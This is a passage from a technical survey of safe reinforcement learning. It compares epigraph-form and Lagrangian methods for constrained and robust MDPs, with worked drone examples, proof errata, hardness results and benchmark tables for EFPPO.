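For the drone, returns never exceed 10, and the detour has return 6 and slack $B$. This guarantees a multiplier of at most 16 for a 25% allowance and 400 for a 1% allowance, and gives no limit for a zero allowance. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) uses a bound of the same kind, $2/\varphi$. (The "zero violation" of its title means that the learned policy keeps to its budget, which may be positive. The method tightens the budget slightly during learning, and that is impossible when the budget is already zero.)

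A finite problem does not need a Slater-type condition. The curve $R(B)$ of a finite linear programme consists of finitely many straight pieces, so its slope just to the right of zero is finite, and setting $\lambda$ to that slope is enough. In the drone example, every $\lambda \ge 4$ gives the correct answer, $d(\lambda) = 6$. Altman's method of approximating a countable state space by finite ones does not need the condition either.

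With infinitely many routes, a suitable multiplier may not exist. Suppose the drone can cut the corner by any distance $v$ beyond the limit, for a return of $6 + 4\sqrt{v}$ and a cost of $v$. The slope of the return at $v = 0$ is infinite. For a given $\lambda$, the drone maximises $6 + 4\sqrt{v} - \lambda v$ by choosing $v = 4/\lambda^2$, so $d(\lambda) = 6 + 4/\lambda$. This tends to the correct value of 6 as $\lambda$ grows, so there is no duality gap, but the drone still cuts the corner a little for every finite $\lambda$, and the method works only as $\lambda$ goes to infinity.

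Neural networks add to the difficulty. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can represent any policy to within an error $\epsilon$, the loss from using it is at most proportional to $\epsilon$. But their bound contains the multiplier of a slightly stricter problem, and they point out that this multiplier is infinite if no policy satisfies the stricter problem. No policy can satisfy a budget below zero, so when the budget is zero the bound guarantees nothing, however accurate the network is.

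### Rescaling, PID control and fixed penalties

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, divide the policy's objective by $1 + \lambda$. The update becomes

$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\nabla J - \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\nabla C,$$

which can't blow up, since the weights add to 1. They are the same weights that the static epigraph form contains implicitly. So and Fan reply that the return now drops out instead. At $\lambda = 4$ it has a weight of 0.2, but at $\lambda = 500$ only 0.002. In the static epigraph problem the weights settle at whatever the current threshold requires, whereas a multiplier that can only rise pushes the weight on return towards zero.

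Stooke and colleagues' main proposal concerns the update of $\lambda$ itself. They observe that the usual rule is what control engineers call integral control, because $\lambda$ is the running total of past violations. Such controllers react late and overshoot. A PID controller adds a proportional term, which responds to the current violation, and a derivative term, which responds to its rate of change:

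$$\lambda = \max\{0,\; K_P \Delta + K_I I + K_D D\}.$$

Here $\Delta = J_c - B$ is the current excess, $I$ is the accumulated excess (never less than zero), and $D$ is any increase in cost since the last update. In the paper's simulated robot tasks, the proportional term damped most of the oscillations and the derivative term prevented overshoot.

Those results are for cost limits between 25 and 200, where the excess can be negative and $\lambda$ can decrease. With a budget of zero, $I$ can only grow. The proportional term does let $\lambda$ fall when a violation shrinks, but never below $K_I I$, which keeps growing. There were no oscillations in $\lambda$ to damp, and So and Fan found that all three coefficients only changed how fast it increased.

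Removing the integral term would stop the growth but leave some failures. The drone flies direct whenever $\lambda$ is below 4, so with $\lambda = K_P C$ and $K_P = 100$, $C$ settles at 0.04, or 4 failures in every 100 flights. Stooke and colleagues keep the integral term for this reason. The benefit of PID control is uncertain even at positive budgets, since *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant improvement over an ordinary Lagrangian method after extensive tuning.

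A fixed penalty avoids the growth. The designer picks $\lambda$ in advance and trains on the reward $r(x) - \lambda \max\{0, -\ell(x)\}$ with any standard algorithm. In the three-route example, every penalty above 4 leads to the detour. But a designer who doesn't know this threshold has to guess, and the same violation might bring a gain of 40 from another starting state. When the drone can cut the corner by any distance, no finite penalty is large enough.

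Setting the penalty too high also causes problems, because a value function with large penalties near failures and small rewards elsewhere is hard for a network to fit. In So and Fan's F16 task, a tenfold increase in the penalty cut the share of safe flights from 65.7% to zero. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) lists avoiding such a sensitive weight as a key benefit of the epigraph form.

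### Small budgets, denser costs and state-wise multipliers

A designer could also replace the zero budget with a small positive one, such as $B = 0.01$. Slater's condition then holds and $\lambda$ can fall, but only slowly. One round of direct flights raises it by $0.99\eta$ and a round of safe flights lowers it by $0.01\eta$, so it takes 99 safe rounds to undo one direct round. The budget also permits failure on 1% of flights. If failure is unavoidable from more than 1% of the drone's starting states, no policy can meet even this budget, and $\lambda$ again grows without limit.

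*AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) tested positive, zero and negative cost limits on simulated robots. It used PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a multiplier, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which restricts each policy update to keep the predicted cost within the limit. Both algorithms brought the average cost down to 0.5 when that was the limit, but neither reached zero when the limit was 0. With a limit of −1, CPO had zero violations but a much lower return, because it then optimised only for the constraint. Negative limits made no real difference to PPO-Lagrangian.

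Changing the cost helped more. The original cost was 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, so it did not increase as the robot approached danger. He et al. replaced it with a cost for every step that brings the robot closer to a hazard. PPO-Lagrangian then came close to zero violations and kept a satisfactory return, although the same cost badly reduced CPO's return. The growth of the multiplier therefore does not fully explain the failures at zero budget. The epigraph form uses a margin that also varies on the safe side of the limit, so part of any advantage over a Lagrangian method with a 0-or-1 cost may come from this extra information. However, the denser cost changes the problem, because it penalizes the drone for flying towards a power line even at a safe distance.

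With the signed margin, the Lagrangian method maximises $J(\pi) + \lambda S(\pi)$, where $S(\pi)$ is the worst margin. Safe flights then lower $\lambda$, so it isn't forced upwards forever, but a wide margin on one flight can offset a failure on another. The direct route has margin −1 and the detour 0.5, so a drone that flies direct a third of the time has an average worst margin of zero and a return of 7.33. $\lambda$ stays near $8/3$, where the two routes tie, and the drone keeps switching between them. Clipping the margin at zero prevents this offsetting but also stops $\lambda$ from falling. For a drone that must pick one route, the epigraph form can use the signed margin safely because it takes a minimum of return and margin instead of adding them.

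A single multiplier also applies the same penalty weight in every state. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this makes policies too cautious in safe regions and leaves them unsafe in dangerous ones. They train a network that gives each state its own multiplier $\lambda(x)$. A state with no safe policy can then have a very large multiplier without increasing the penalty weight in other states.

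Earlier networks of this kind oscillated badly, because changing the multiplier at one state also changes it at similar states. Zhang, Yang and colleagues therefore compute a target for each state,

$$\lambda_{\text{new}}(x) = \max\{0,\; \lambda(x) + \rho F(x)\},$$

and fit the network to these targets by ordinary regression. $F(x)$ measures future violation from $x$, and $\rho$ is now the weight of an extra penalty on the square of the violation, which reacts before the multipliers have caught up. They prove that the multipliers converge and that the limiting policy is both feasible and optimal, which presupposes that a feasible policy exists. If $F$ is a discounted count of failures, it is never negative, so the multiplier at each state still can't fall. The growth is confined to the states that cause it, as far as the network can keep neighbouring states apart. This is the most direct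 Lagrangian answer to So and Fan's objection, but it requires a network of multipliers where the epigraph form needs one extra number.

### What the epigraph form costs

The threshold $z$ is an extra input to both the policy and the value function, so both must be learned for every threshold instead of for a single multiplier. So and Fan draw a new random threshold at the start of every training episode, from zero up to an estimate of the highest possible total cost. Most of these thresholds are far from the one that the final controller uses. They can set the range with some confidence because $z$ is in the same units as the return. A multiplier is in units of return per unit of violation, and its optimal value is much harder to guess.

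The epigraph form requires modest changes to the software. A Lagrangian method can use a standard algorithm unchanged, while So and Fan had to redefine the value function, returns and advantage estimates in the algorithm they used. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (2026) compares the epigraph form with a standard method on a task where a surgeon and a robot jointly guide an instrument. The epigraph version passes $z$ through two additional network layers. With a fixed model of the surgeon, it also trains three value networks (for the task, the human's safety and the robot's safety), while the standard method trains one.

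Searching for the best threshold adds more work. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) describes finding the exact optimum as non-trivial in practice, and *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) replaces root-finding because of the computation it requires. So and Fan train another network to predict the result of bisection for each state, so that the controller doesn't have to repeat the search at every step. However, any error in that network directly affects the controller's behaviour.

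Learning can also be slower because the minimum passes on the gradient of only one term at a time. Suppose there is a slow detour with a return of 4 and the same margin of 0.5 as the ordinary one. At a threshold of 3, both score 0.5, so there is no incentive to take the faster one. Their scores differ only at thresholds above 3.5. A Lagrangian would score the faster detour 2 higher at every $\lambda$. However, Kitamura and colleagues see an advantage in following one gradient at a time, since the gradients of return and cost can cancel when the dynamics are uncertain.

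The worst margin narrows the signal further because it depends on a single moment of the flight, whereas a sum of costs gives a signal for every violation. In So and Fan's policy-gradient formula, an action contributes to the gradient only if the margin at every step so far is at least as large as the value of what follows. When the lowest margin of a flight determines its score, the drone's actions after that point don't affect the score and receive no gradient from that flight. So and Fan start training flights from random states, so a later part of one route can be the start of another flight.

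Finally, the state-wise epigraph form can't express a tolerable average failure rate. An operator who accepts failure on a quarter of flights can set $B = 0.25$ in a constrained MDP and get a return of 7, while the state-wise form gives 6. Relaxing its test from $\hat V(x,z) \ge 0$ to $\hat V(x,z) \ge -1$ doesn't help, because the direct route then passes the test on every flight, not on one in four. The relaxed test limits how far the drone may intrude but not how often. The static form $W(z)$ can express the allowance, but it depends on averages over a randomised policy, which the deterministic recursion for $\hat V$ doesn't compute.

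## Random and uncertain dynamics

The recursion for $\hat V$ assumes that each action leads to one known next state. If the next state is random, averaging over the possible next states, as Bellman's equation does for returns, gives the wrong answer, because the average of a minimum isn't the minimum of the averages.

### A delivery that pays 10 or 0

Suppose the drone flies to a customer who is at home half the time. A delivery earns 10 and a wasted trip earns 0. The margin is always 1, and $\gamma = 1$. The expected return is 5 and the drone can't fail, so the highest safe expected return is 5.

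Once the drone knows whether the customer is in, the score is $\min\{1,\, 10 - z\}$ if she is and $\min\{1,\, -z\}$ if she isn't. For thresholds between −1 and 9, the average of the two is

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot (-z) = \frac{1 - z}{2},$$

which is at least zero only for $z \le 1$. The averaged recursion therefore puts the highest safe return at 1.

At $z = 5$, a delivery exceeds the threshold by 5 and a wasted trip falls short by 5. The minimum caps the surplus at the margin of 1 but leaves the shortfall at −5, so the average is −2 instead of 0.

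The answer also depends on the units of the margin, which did not affect $z^*$ when moves were deterministic. If the margin is $m$, the largest threshold that passes is the smaller of $m$ and 5. In centimetres the recursion gives the correct 5, and in kilometres it gives 0.001. Very small units remove the cap at $m$, but they also increase the numerical size of every violation, so the method then acts like a large fixed penalty on failure.

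Using the worst outcome instead of the average gives 0, the return the drone is guaranteed to get, and using the best outcome gives 10.

One repair is to let the next threshold depend on what happens. The drone could require a return of 10 if the customer is at home and 0 if she is out. These average 5, and each outcome meets its own threshold exactly. With $\gamma = 1$, the general rule is

$$\hat V(x,z) = \min\Big\{\ell(x),\; \max_{a,\,\zeta}\, \min_{x'} \hat V\big(x', \zeta(x')\big)\Big\}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\zeta(x')] = z - r(x),$$

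where $\zeta$ assigns a threshold to every possible next state. A threshold then passes exactly when some policy never fails and has an expected return of at least $z$. The price is that the agent must choose a whole function $\zeta$ at each step, and it needs to know the transition probabilities.

An agent that knows the probabilities can more simply maximise the ordinary expected return over the actions that leave it able to stay safe whatever happens. This is the same approach that makes safety filtering optimal, and it also gives 5, without a threshold.

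### What the nested expectation measures

So and Fan have deterministic dynamics but still face the averaging problem, because their policy chooses actions at random during training in order to explore. They define the value of such a policy by a nested expectation. With signs changed to rewards and $\gamma = 1$, it is

$$\hat V^\pi(x,z) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\min\{\ell(x),\; \hat V^\pi(x', z')\}\big].$$

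The $\hat V^\pi$ on the right-hand side is itself an average over the next action, and so on along the trajectory. This recursive definition leads to a formula for the policy gradient, but $\hat V^\pi$ is not the average score of whole runs.

Suppose the drone passes a pylon with a margin of 0.5, reaches open air with a margin of 3, and then takes one of two paths with equal probability, one with margin 3 and the other with margin −1. Let the threshold be so low that the return doesn't matter. The nested value is $(3 - 1)/2 = 1$ at the random choice and $\min\{0.5,\, 1\} = 0.5$ at the pylon, which passes the test although half of the runs fail. The average of the worst margins over whole runs is $(0.5 - 1)/2 = -0.25$. The nested value is never below the average score of whole runs, and a positive nested value puts no useful limit on how often the agent fails.

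For a randomised policy, then, the nested value is only a training signal. Maximising it still leads to the right policy, because $\hat V^\pi$ averages over actions and an average can't exceed its largest term, so always choosing the best action is at least as good as mixing actions. If both the policy and the dynamics are deterministic, there is only one trajectory, so the nested value equals the ordinary epigraph score.

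So and Fan therefore deploy only the mode of the learned policy, its most probable action in each state. Before the bisection, they freeze this deterministic policy and retrain the value function on it. In the pylon example, the retrained value would be 0.5 if the mode is the clear path and −1 if it is the other path.

They could not use the standard deterministic policy gradient theorem to train a deterministic policy from the start, because its proof assumes that the next state has a continuous probability distribution. They also wanted the policy's randomness, which smooths the optimisation and makes the policy less likely to settle too early on a poor solution.

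### One recorded outcome per action

Even if an agent doesn't randomise its actions, the dynamics can still be random, for example because of wind. The agent then has to learn the range of outcomes from data, but an offline dataset records only one next state for each action taken, and exactly the same state and action hardly ever occur twice in a continuous state space.

One outcome is enough to estimate an average without bias, since errors in different records tend to cancel. But a single outcome is usually better than the worst case and never worse, so it tends to overestimate the minimum.

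No algorithm can reliably distinguish a manoeuvre that is always safe from one that fails 1% of the time if the data contain only a few attempts. A single attempt at the risky manoeuvre has a 99% chance of looking the same as an attempt at the safe one. After 100 attempts, there is still a 37% chance that the record contains no failure, and it takes about 300 attempts to bring that chance below 5%.

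A neural network can pool records from similar states, but if it minimises squared error it learns the average, and with it the threshold of 1 in the delivery example. (Leaning towards the best recorded outcomes, as expectile methods do, has the opposite fault of crediting the agent with lucky transitions.)

The difficulty is smaller with a simulator. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP*, sample many next states for each state and action and estimate the transition probabilities from the counts. Because the real world may differ from the simulator, they then plan for every set of probabilities close to the estimate.

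### Robust constrained MDPs

A transition law $P$ gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. In a robust constrained MDP, the designer knows only that the true law lies in some set $\mathcal{U}$, and the policy must do well under the worst member:

$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} J_P(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{P \in \mathcal{U}} J_{c,P}(\pi) \le B.$$

The worst law for return can differ from the worst law for cost. For example, a headwind might delay the drone's deliveries, while a crosswind might push it towards the power line.

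The worst case depends on the shape of $\mathcal{U}$. If the wind blows all day from either the east or the west, $\mathcal{U}$ contains two laws. If the wind can differ from place to place, the worst case can combine an east wind in one place with a west wind in another. The set is called rectangular if it allows every such combination, with the transition for each state and action chosen independently. Grand-Clément (2026) explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that rectangular sets let the classical fixed-point algorithms for MDPs carry over to robust ones. The drawback is that the policy is more cautious, because it has to prepare for combinations of winds that may never occur together.

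The constraint is on an expected cost, so the static epigraph form applies:

$$W(z) = \max_\pi \min\Big\{\min_{P} J_P(\pi) - z,\;\; B - \max_{P} J_{c,P}(\pi)\Big\}.$$

All averaging happens before the outer minimum, so the problem in the delivery example doesn't arise.

### How two laws trap a Lagrangian method

With several transition laws, maximising the Lagrangian at a fixed $\lambda$ no longer amounts to solving an ordinary MDP, because the return and the cost may come from different laws and so can't be merged into the single reward $r - \lambda c$.

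In 2024, Kitamura and colleagues turned this into a counterexample with four states, two actions and two laws. One law is worst for the objective and the other for the constraint. If the policy always takes action 2, a small shift towards action 1 improves the objective under the first law and worsens the constraint cost under the second. At $\lambda = 1$ the two gradients cancel in every state, so a gradient method stops, even though always taking action 1 gives a better Lagrangian.

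A small advantage $\delta$ for action 2 turns this flat point into a strict local optimum, which pulls nearby policies back. The paper plots the case $\gamma = 0.4$ and $\delta = 0.09$, where the Lagrangian (a cost, so lower is better) is about 2.51 at the local optimum and 2.45 for the policy that always takes action 1.

The gap can be much larger when $\gamma$ is close to 1. The theorem gives a lower bound of $3\gamma/(16(1-\gamma))$. The proof sets $\delta = \gamma/4$, which gives only a third of that bound, but $\delta = \gamma/12$ gives all of it, so the theorem still holds.

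### The epigraph algorithm and its guarantee

Kitamura and colleagues proposed the epigraph form to prevent gradients from canceling each other. For each threshold in the bisection, an inner loop evaluates the current policy under every law, finds the smallest term in the score, and takes a gradient step on that term alone. They argued that this prevents cancellation because the method never adds two gradients.

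They claimed that the inner problem has no suboptimal stationary points if every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. From this they derived that, after on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ policy evaluations, the algorithm would find a policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best and whose costs exceed their budgets by at most $\varepsilon$. At that rate, halving $\varepsilon$ takes 16 times as many evaluations.

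They tested the method on small random problems with five constraints, averaging over ten random seeds. The first setting had five possible transition laws, the second allowed all laws within a given statistical distance of an estimate, and the third was an ordinary CMDP. In all three, the epigraph method quickly found a policy that satisfied the constraints at a low objective cost. The Lagrangian method found no such policy in the second setting, and averaging its successive policies failed in the first.

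These results don't depend on the proof. However, linear programming supplied the true optimum only for the ordinary CMDP, where both the epigraph method and a Lagrangian method that averaged visit frequencies came close to it. In the two robust settings, the experiments show that the policies were feasible and had low cost, but not that they were near-optimal.

### The error in the proof

When two terms in the score tie for smallest, the score has a kink, and any weighted average of their gradients is a subgradient there. The proof showed that each gradient gives a direction of improvement unless the policy is already optimal, but it assumed without proof that the same holds for their averages. The erratum gives a counterexample in which the gradients are −1 and 1, so neither is zero but their average is. At ties, the epigraph method can therefore get stuck because gradients cancel, as the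 Lagrangian method did.

The 2024 proof was meant to repair an earlier proof by Qiuhao Wang, Chin Pang Ho and Marek Petrik, which had bounded a positive quantity by a negative one.

*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the conclusion of this faulty proof is also false. The counterexample has no constraints, only a cost to minimise. It has two resting states, A and B, and a toll state that costs 1 to leave. The agent starts at A or B with probability 0.45 each and at the toll state with probability 0.1, and $\gamma = 0.9$.

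Under law 1, action 1 takes the agent from either resting place to A. Action 2 keeps the agent at B, but takes it from A to the toll state, which leads to B. Law 2 is the same with A and B swapped.

An agent that always takes action 1 incurs a cost only if it starts at the toll state, so its expected cost is 0.1. If it always takes action 2, it also incurs a cost one step later if it starts in the wrong resting place, which adds $0.45 \times 0.9 = 0.405$ for a total of 0.505. Each total is the same under either law.

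Small changes can't get the agent from the worse policy to the better one. Suppose it takes action 1 with a small probability $p$ at A and keeps taking action 2 at B. Under law 1 this slightly delays the toll and saves about $0.04p$. Under law 2, A is where the agent rests, and every departure leads to a toll, so the cost rises by about $7.3p$. The same holds at B with the laws swapped. Changing both places together doesn't help until the change is nearly complete:

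| Probability of action 1 in both places | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.505 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.10 |

Always taking action 2 is thus a strict local minimum of the cost. A gradient method that starts there takes a small step under one law. The other law is then the worst, so the method steps back. Kitamura and colleagues prove that with a small enough step size $\eta$, the method's action probabilities never move more than $3\eta$ from their starting values.

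Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, had already found a strict local minimum in a three-stage problem with two laws. This minimum has a cost of 0, while the best policy has a cost of −1.

### Why no other algorithm is likely to restore the guarantee

A better search method might escape local optima, but the 2026 paper also proves that the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

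The proof encodes 3-SAT, the problem of setting each variable to true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. A clause gives required values for three variables and is satisfied if at least one of them has its required value. The robust problem has one law per clause. Under a clause's law, the agent goes to that clause, picks one of its variables and sets it to true or false. If the value differs from the one the clause requires, the agent incurs a cost of 1 at every later step; otherwise it incurs none. The policy must set a variable the same way regardless of which clause the agent came from, so a worst-case cost of zero is possible exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause.

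If no assignment satisfies the 3-SAT formula, the worst-case cost at $\gamma = 0.9$ is at least 3.6 on a scale from 0 to 10. Even a rough approximation of this cost would therefore determine whether the formula is satisfiable.

A robust MDP with a rectangular uncertainty set is tractable without constraints, and gradient methods find its optimum. With many constraints, finding a near-optimal policy is NP-hard even when the set is rectangular, and so is deciding whether any policy satisfies all the constraints.

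In these proofs, the number of laws or constraints grows with the number of clauses. Li shows that two laws are enough for NP-hardness, by encoding the problem of dividing a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. Each number is a cost that the agent incurs under one law or the other, depending on its action, and the worst-case cost is lowest when the two totals match. An agent that randomised could split each number evenly between the two laws, so Li adds a cost for randomising. This result concerns the exact optimum, and neither paper rules out a fast approximate method for two laws.

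### What still holds, and the ordinary CMDP

The parts of the 2024 paper that don't rely on the faulty step are unaffected.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The epigraph form has the same optimum as the robust CMDP | holds |
| The best inner score never rises with the return threshold | holds |
| Bisection finds a near-optimal policy if the inner solver does | holds |
| Two laws can trap a Lagrangian gradient method | holds |
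| The inner problem has no suboptimal stationary points | false in general |
| The algorithm needs of order $\varepsilon^{-4}$ evaluations | false in general |

If the inner solver is within $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ of the best score and policy evaluation is accurate to $\varepsilon_{\text{est}}$, then after $K$ bisection tests the final policy is within $2(\varepsilon_{\text{opt}} + \varepsilon_{\text{est}}) + 2^{-K}/(1-\gamma)$ of optimal. The last term is negligible after about 20 tests, so nearly all the error comes from the inner solver.

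An inner solver that gets stuck errs toward caution, because it accepts a threshold only after finding a policy that meets it. With a finite set of laws, it can check that policy exactly. If it wrongly rejects a threshold, the agent loses return, or the designer concludes that no safe policy exists when one does.

The two false claims are true for an ordinary CMDP. The 2026 paper proves that the inner problem has no suboptimal stationary points if every state can be a starting state and each policy has a unique worst-case law. A CMDP has only one law, so it always meets the uniqueness condition. The return and several costs may still tie for the smallest term, because only the law has to be unique.

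Visit frequencies show why ties are harmless here. As in the proof that the duality gap is zero, mixing the visit frequencies of two policies gives a policy whose return and cost are mixed in the same proportion. Moving the frequencies 1% of the way towards those of a better policy therefore raises the score by at least 1% of the difference between the two policies' scores. If the agent can start anywhere, a small change in frequencies is also a small change in action probabilities, so whenever a better policy exists, some small change to the current one improves the score. With two laws, the same policy has two sets of visit frequencies, and a change that mixes one set in a given proportion generally doesn't mix the other in that proportion.

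The order $\varepsilon^{-4}$ therefore holds again for ordinary CMDPs, assuming exact gradients. The bound has little practical value because it includes the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-18}$, which is $10^{18}$ at $\gamma = 0.9$, and because linear programming already solves these problems.

The condition also doesn't help with a finite list of several laws. Li shows that if the worst law is unique for every policy, the same law must be worst for all of them, because the worst law can't change without a tie in between. The designer could then drop the others, leaving a problem with a single law. The condition is more useful for infinite sets, where a penalty on departures from an estimated law can make the worst case unique.

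### Policies that remember the budget

So far, every policy in the robust problem has depended only on the current state. Ganguly and Ghosh show that this restriction can reduce return even when the set of laws is rectangular. In their example, the agent passes through one of two states, each with an estimated probability of 0.5. One state gives a reward of 1 and the other gives a safety credit of 1. Both lead to a final state, where the agent chooses between a reward of 1 and a credit of 1. The agent's expected credit must be at least 1 under the worst law.

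An agent that remembers where it has been can take whichever of the two it is missing, so it always ends with a reward of 1 and a credit of 1, whatever the probabilities are.

A policy without memory must choose the credit with some fixed probability $q$. Suppose the true probabilities lie between 0.4 and 0.6. In the worst case for safety, the first stage gives an expected credit of 0.4, so $q$ must be at least 0.6. In the worst case for reward, the first stage gives an expected reward of 0.4 and the final choice adds another 0.4, for a total of 0.8. If the probabilities are exactly 0.5, there is no loss, because $q = 0.5$ makes the expected credit and the expected reward both 1.

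They address this by adding the remaining budget to the state, much as the epigraph recursion adds the remaining return. For a single constraint, they give an algorithm whose number of simulator samples grows as $\varepsilon^{-2}$. But it applies the constraint separately at every state and remaining budget, which is stricter than limiting the overall average. In the two-depot example from the comparison with CMDPs, the direct route is worth 4 more than the detour at one depot and 1 more at the other. With a 25% allowance for failure, the algorithm permits 25% of the flights from each depot to be direct, which adds 0.625 to the average return. A limit on the overall average would let the whole allowance be used at the first depot, which adds 1.

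The hardness proofs apply to memoryless policies, because in the 3-SAT construction an agent that remembered which clause it came from could set each variable to suit that clause, and its cost would always be zero. Letting a policy depend on the whole history removes this particular obstacle, but Li notes that the memory needed to store such a policy can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

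## Training with a simulator or a known model

A simulator that can start from any state lets an agent learn the epigraph value by trial and error. In EFPPO, So and Fan do this by adapting proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, repeatedly runs the current policy and changes it slightly in the direction that raises its value.

### How EFPPO works

EFPPO trains one policy network and one value network, both with the threshold as an extra input, and then searches for the best threshold at each state.

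1. Draw a random starting state and a random threshold.
2. Run the policy for a fixed number of steps, updating the threshold after each reward.
3. Estimate each action's advantage, which is how much better it turned out than the policy's average.
4. Make actions with positive advantages more likely, refit the value network, and return to step 1 until training converges.
5. Freeze the policy at its most probable action in each state, and retrain the value network on this deterministic policy.
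6. Draw a new set of random states, find $z^*$ for each by bisection, and train another network to predict $z^*$ from the state.

The finished controller is $\pi(x, z^*(x))$.

Step 3 needs an estimate of what followed each action. With $\gamma = 1$, looking $n$ steps ahead gives

$$\min\big\{\ell(x_t),\, \dots,\, \ell(x_{t+n-1}),\; \hat V(x_{t+n}, z_{t+n})\big\}.$$

With a small $n$, the estimate depends mostly on the value network, which may be wrong, while increasing $n$ makes it depend more on a single run, which may be unrepresentative. EFPPO averages the estimates over many values of $n$, as ordinary PPO does. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is possible only because the epigraph value has a recursion over states and thresholds.

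Because of step 5, the bisection measures what the learned policy achieves rather than what a perfect policy could achieve. So and Fan illustrate this with a simulated one-legged hopping robot that must stop at a target without tipping over. A perfect policy should manage this even at the most demanding threshold, 0. Under the learned policy, the robot moves too aggressively at that threshold and tips over. At −2.8 it keeps its torso upright but hops slowly and overshoots the target, and at −0.75 it stops safely. Choosing the right threshold therefore partly makes up for imperfect training.

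The designer also has to choose the range of thresholds. To set it, So and Fan ran a few training iterations, took the largest total cost seen and multiplied it by about 1.5. Early policies are usually poor, so the range tends to be too wide rather than too narrow. They did this once per task and didn't tune the range further.

### Which actions count towards the gradient

Step 4 needs the gradient of the policy's value with respect to the network weights $\theta$. Written as a sum over time steps, with rewards instead of costs and $\gamma = 1$, it is

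$$\nabla_\theta \hat V^\pi(x_0,z_0) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k} \xi_k\, \hat Q^\pi(x_k,z_k,a_k)\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_k \mid x_k,z_k)\Big],$$

where $\hat Q^\pi(x_k,z_k,a_k) = \min\{\ell(x_k),\, \hat V^\pi(x_{k+1},z_{k+1})\}$. The factor $\xi_k$ is 1 if $\ell(x_t) \ge \hat V^\pi(x_{t+1},z_{t+1})$ at every step $t$ before $k$, and 0 otherwise.

Without $\xi_k$, this would be the ordinary policy gradient theorem. The factor removes actions taken after the moment that determines the flight's score, since they can't change the score.

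So and Fan's statement of the theorem also applies the condition to step $k$ itself, which their derivation doesn't support. Suppose the drone is at a margin of 0.5 and can choose a path with value 2 or one with value 0.2. The action values are 0.5 and 0.2, so the first path is better. The stricter condition discards the first path because 0.5 is less than 2, so the gradient makes the worse path more likely. EFPPO subtracts the policy's average value from each action value before updating, which corrects the direction of the update in this example.

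### The hopper and the F16

So and Fan's two hardest tasks were the hopper, with 12 state variables, and the F16, with 17. The hopper had to keep its torso above a minimum height and nearly upright. The F16 had to settle between 50 and 150 feet above the ground, inside a corridor 400 feet wide and 1,000 feet high. A run counts as settled if it spends its last 50 steps in the target region.

| Method | Hopper safe | Hopper settled | F16 safe | F16 settled |
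|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 0% | 89.3% | 0% | 91.7% |
| PPO, penalty 1 | 67.6% | 66.1% | 65.7% | 74.2% |
| PPO, penalty 10 | 3.7% | 8.7% | 0% | 9.2% |
| PID Lagrangian | 72.4% | 8.7% | 82.7% | 1.2% |
| EFPPO | 83.3% | 84.3% | 82.3% | 84.3% |

On the F16, the Lagrangian method was as safe as EFPPO but almost never did the task. In the fixed-threshold runs described earlier, a single trained policy showed both kinds of behaviour, depending on the threshold. With the lenient threshold of −1.8, its safe flights had an average cost of 2.81, compared with 0.72 with the estimated $z^*$.

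PPO without a penalty settled the jet on 91.7% of runs but broke the constraint on all of them, so a settled run isn't necessarily safe. EFPPO's safety and settling rates on the F16 add up to 166.6%, so at least 66.6% of its runs were both safe and settled. PPO with a penalty of 1 achieved both on at most 65.7%. On the hopper, the corresponding figures are at least 67.6% for EFPPO and at most 66.1% for PPO. EFPPO therefore beat the best fixed penalty tested on both tasks, but its lead may have been small. However, So and Fan tested only two non-zero penalties, and a value between 1 and 10 might have done better.

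The Lagrangian baseline is the PID method of Stooke and colleagues. So and Fan set its cost limit to zero, tuned its three coefficients by hand and gave it the same type of network as EFPPO. They took reasonable care with the baseline. The task requires a cost limit of zero, although that setting suits Lagrangian methods least.

The same baseline did well on two simpler tasks with two state variables each. It was safe and settled on every run, with a cost of 1.314 against EFPPO's 1.285 on one task and 0.365 against 0.363 on the other. Those tests started only from states where safety was possible, whereas the hopper and F16 tests may have included starts where a violation was unavoidable. This fits the argument that unavoidable violations drive the multiplier up. But the hopper and F16 tasks also have many more state variables, so the results can't separate the two causes. So and Fan don't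 report how much results varied across training runs for any method.

### Teams of robots

Zhang and colleagues extend the method to teams of robots with an algorithm called Def-MARL. Each robot sees only its surroundings, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the size of the team, so a single central controller soon becomes impractical. Def-MARL trains the robots together, and each one then acts on its own observations.

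Of the two value networks described earlier, the one for total cost takes the full state as input, and the one for the worst margin takes only a robot's own observations. The total-cost network is therefore of no use after training, because no robot sees the full state. Each robot searches for its threshold with the safety network alone. Let $S_i(\pi(\cdot,z))$ be robot $i$'s worst margin when the team follows the policy for threshold $z$. With returns instead of costs, the rule is

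$$z_i = \max\{z : S_i(\pi(\cdot,z)) \ge 0\}, \qquad z = \min_i z_i.$$

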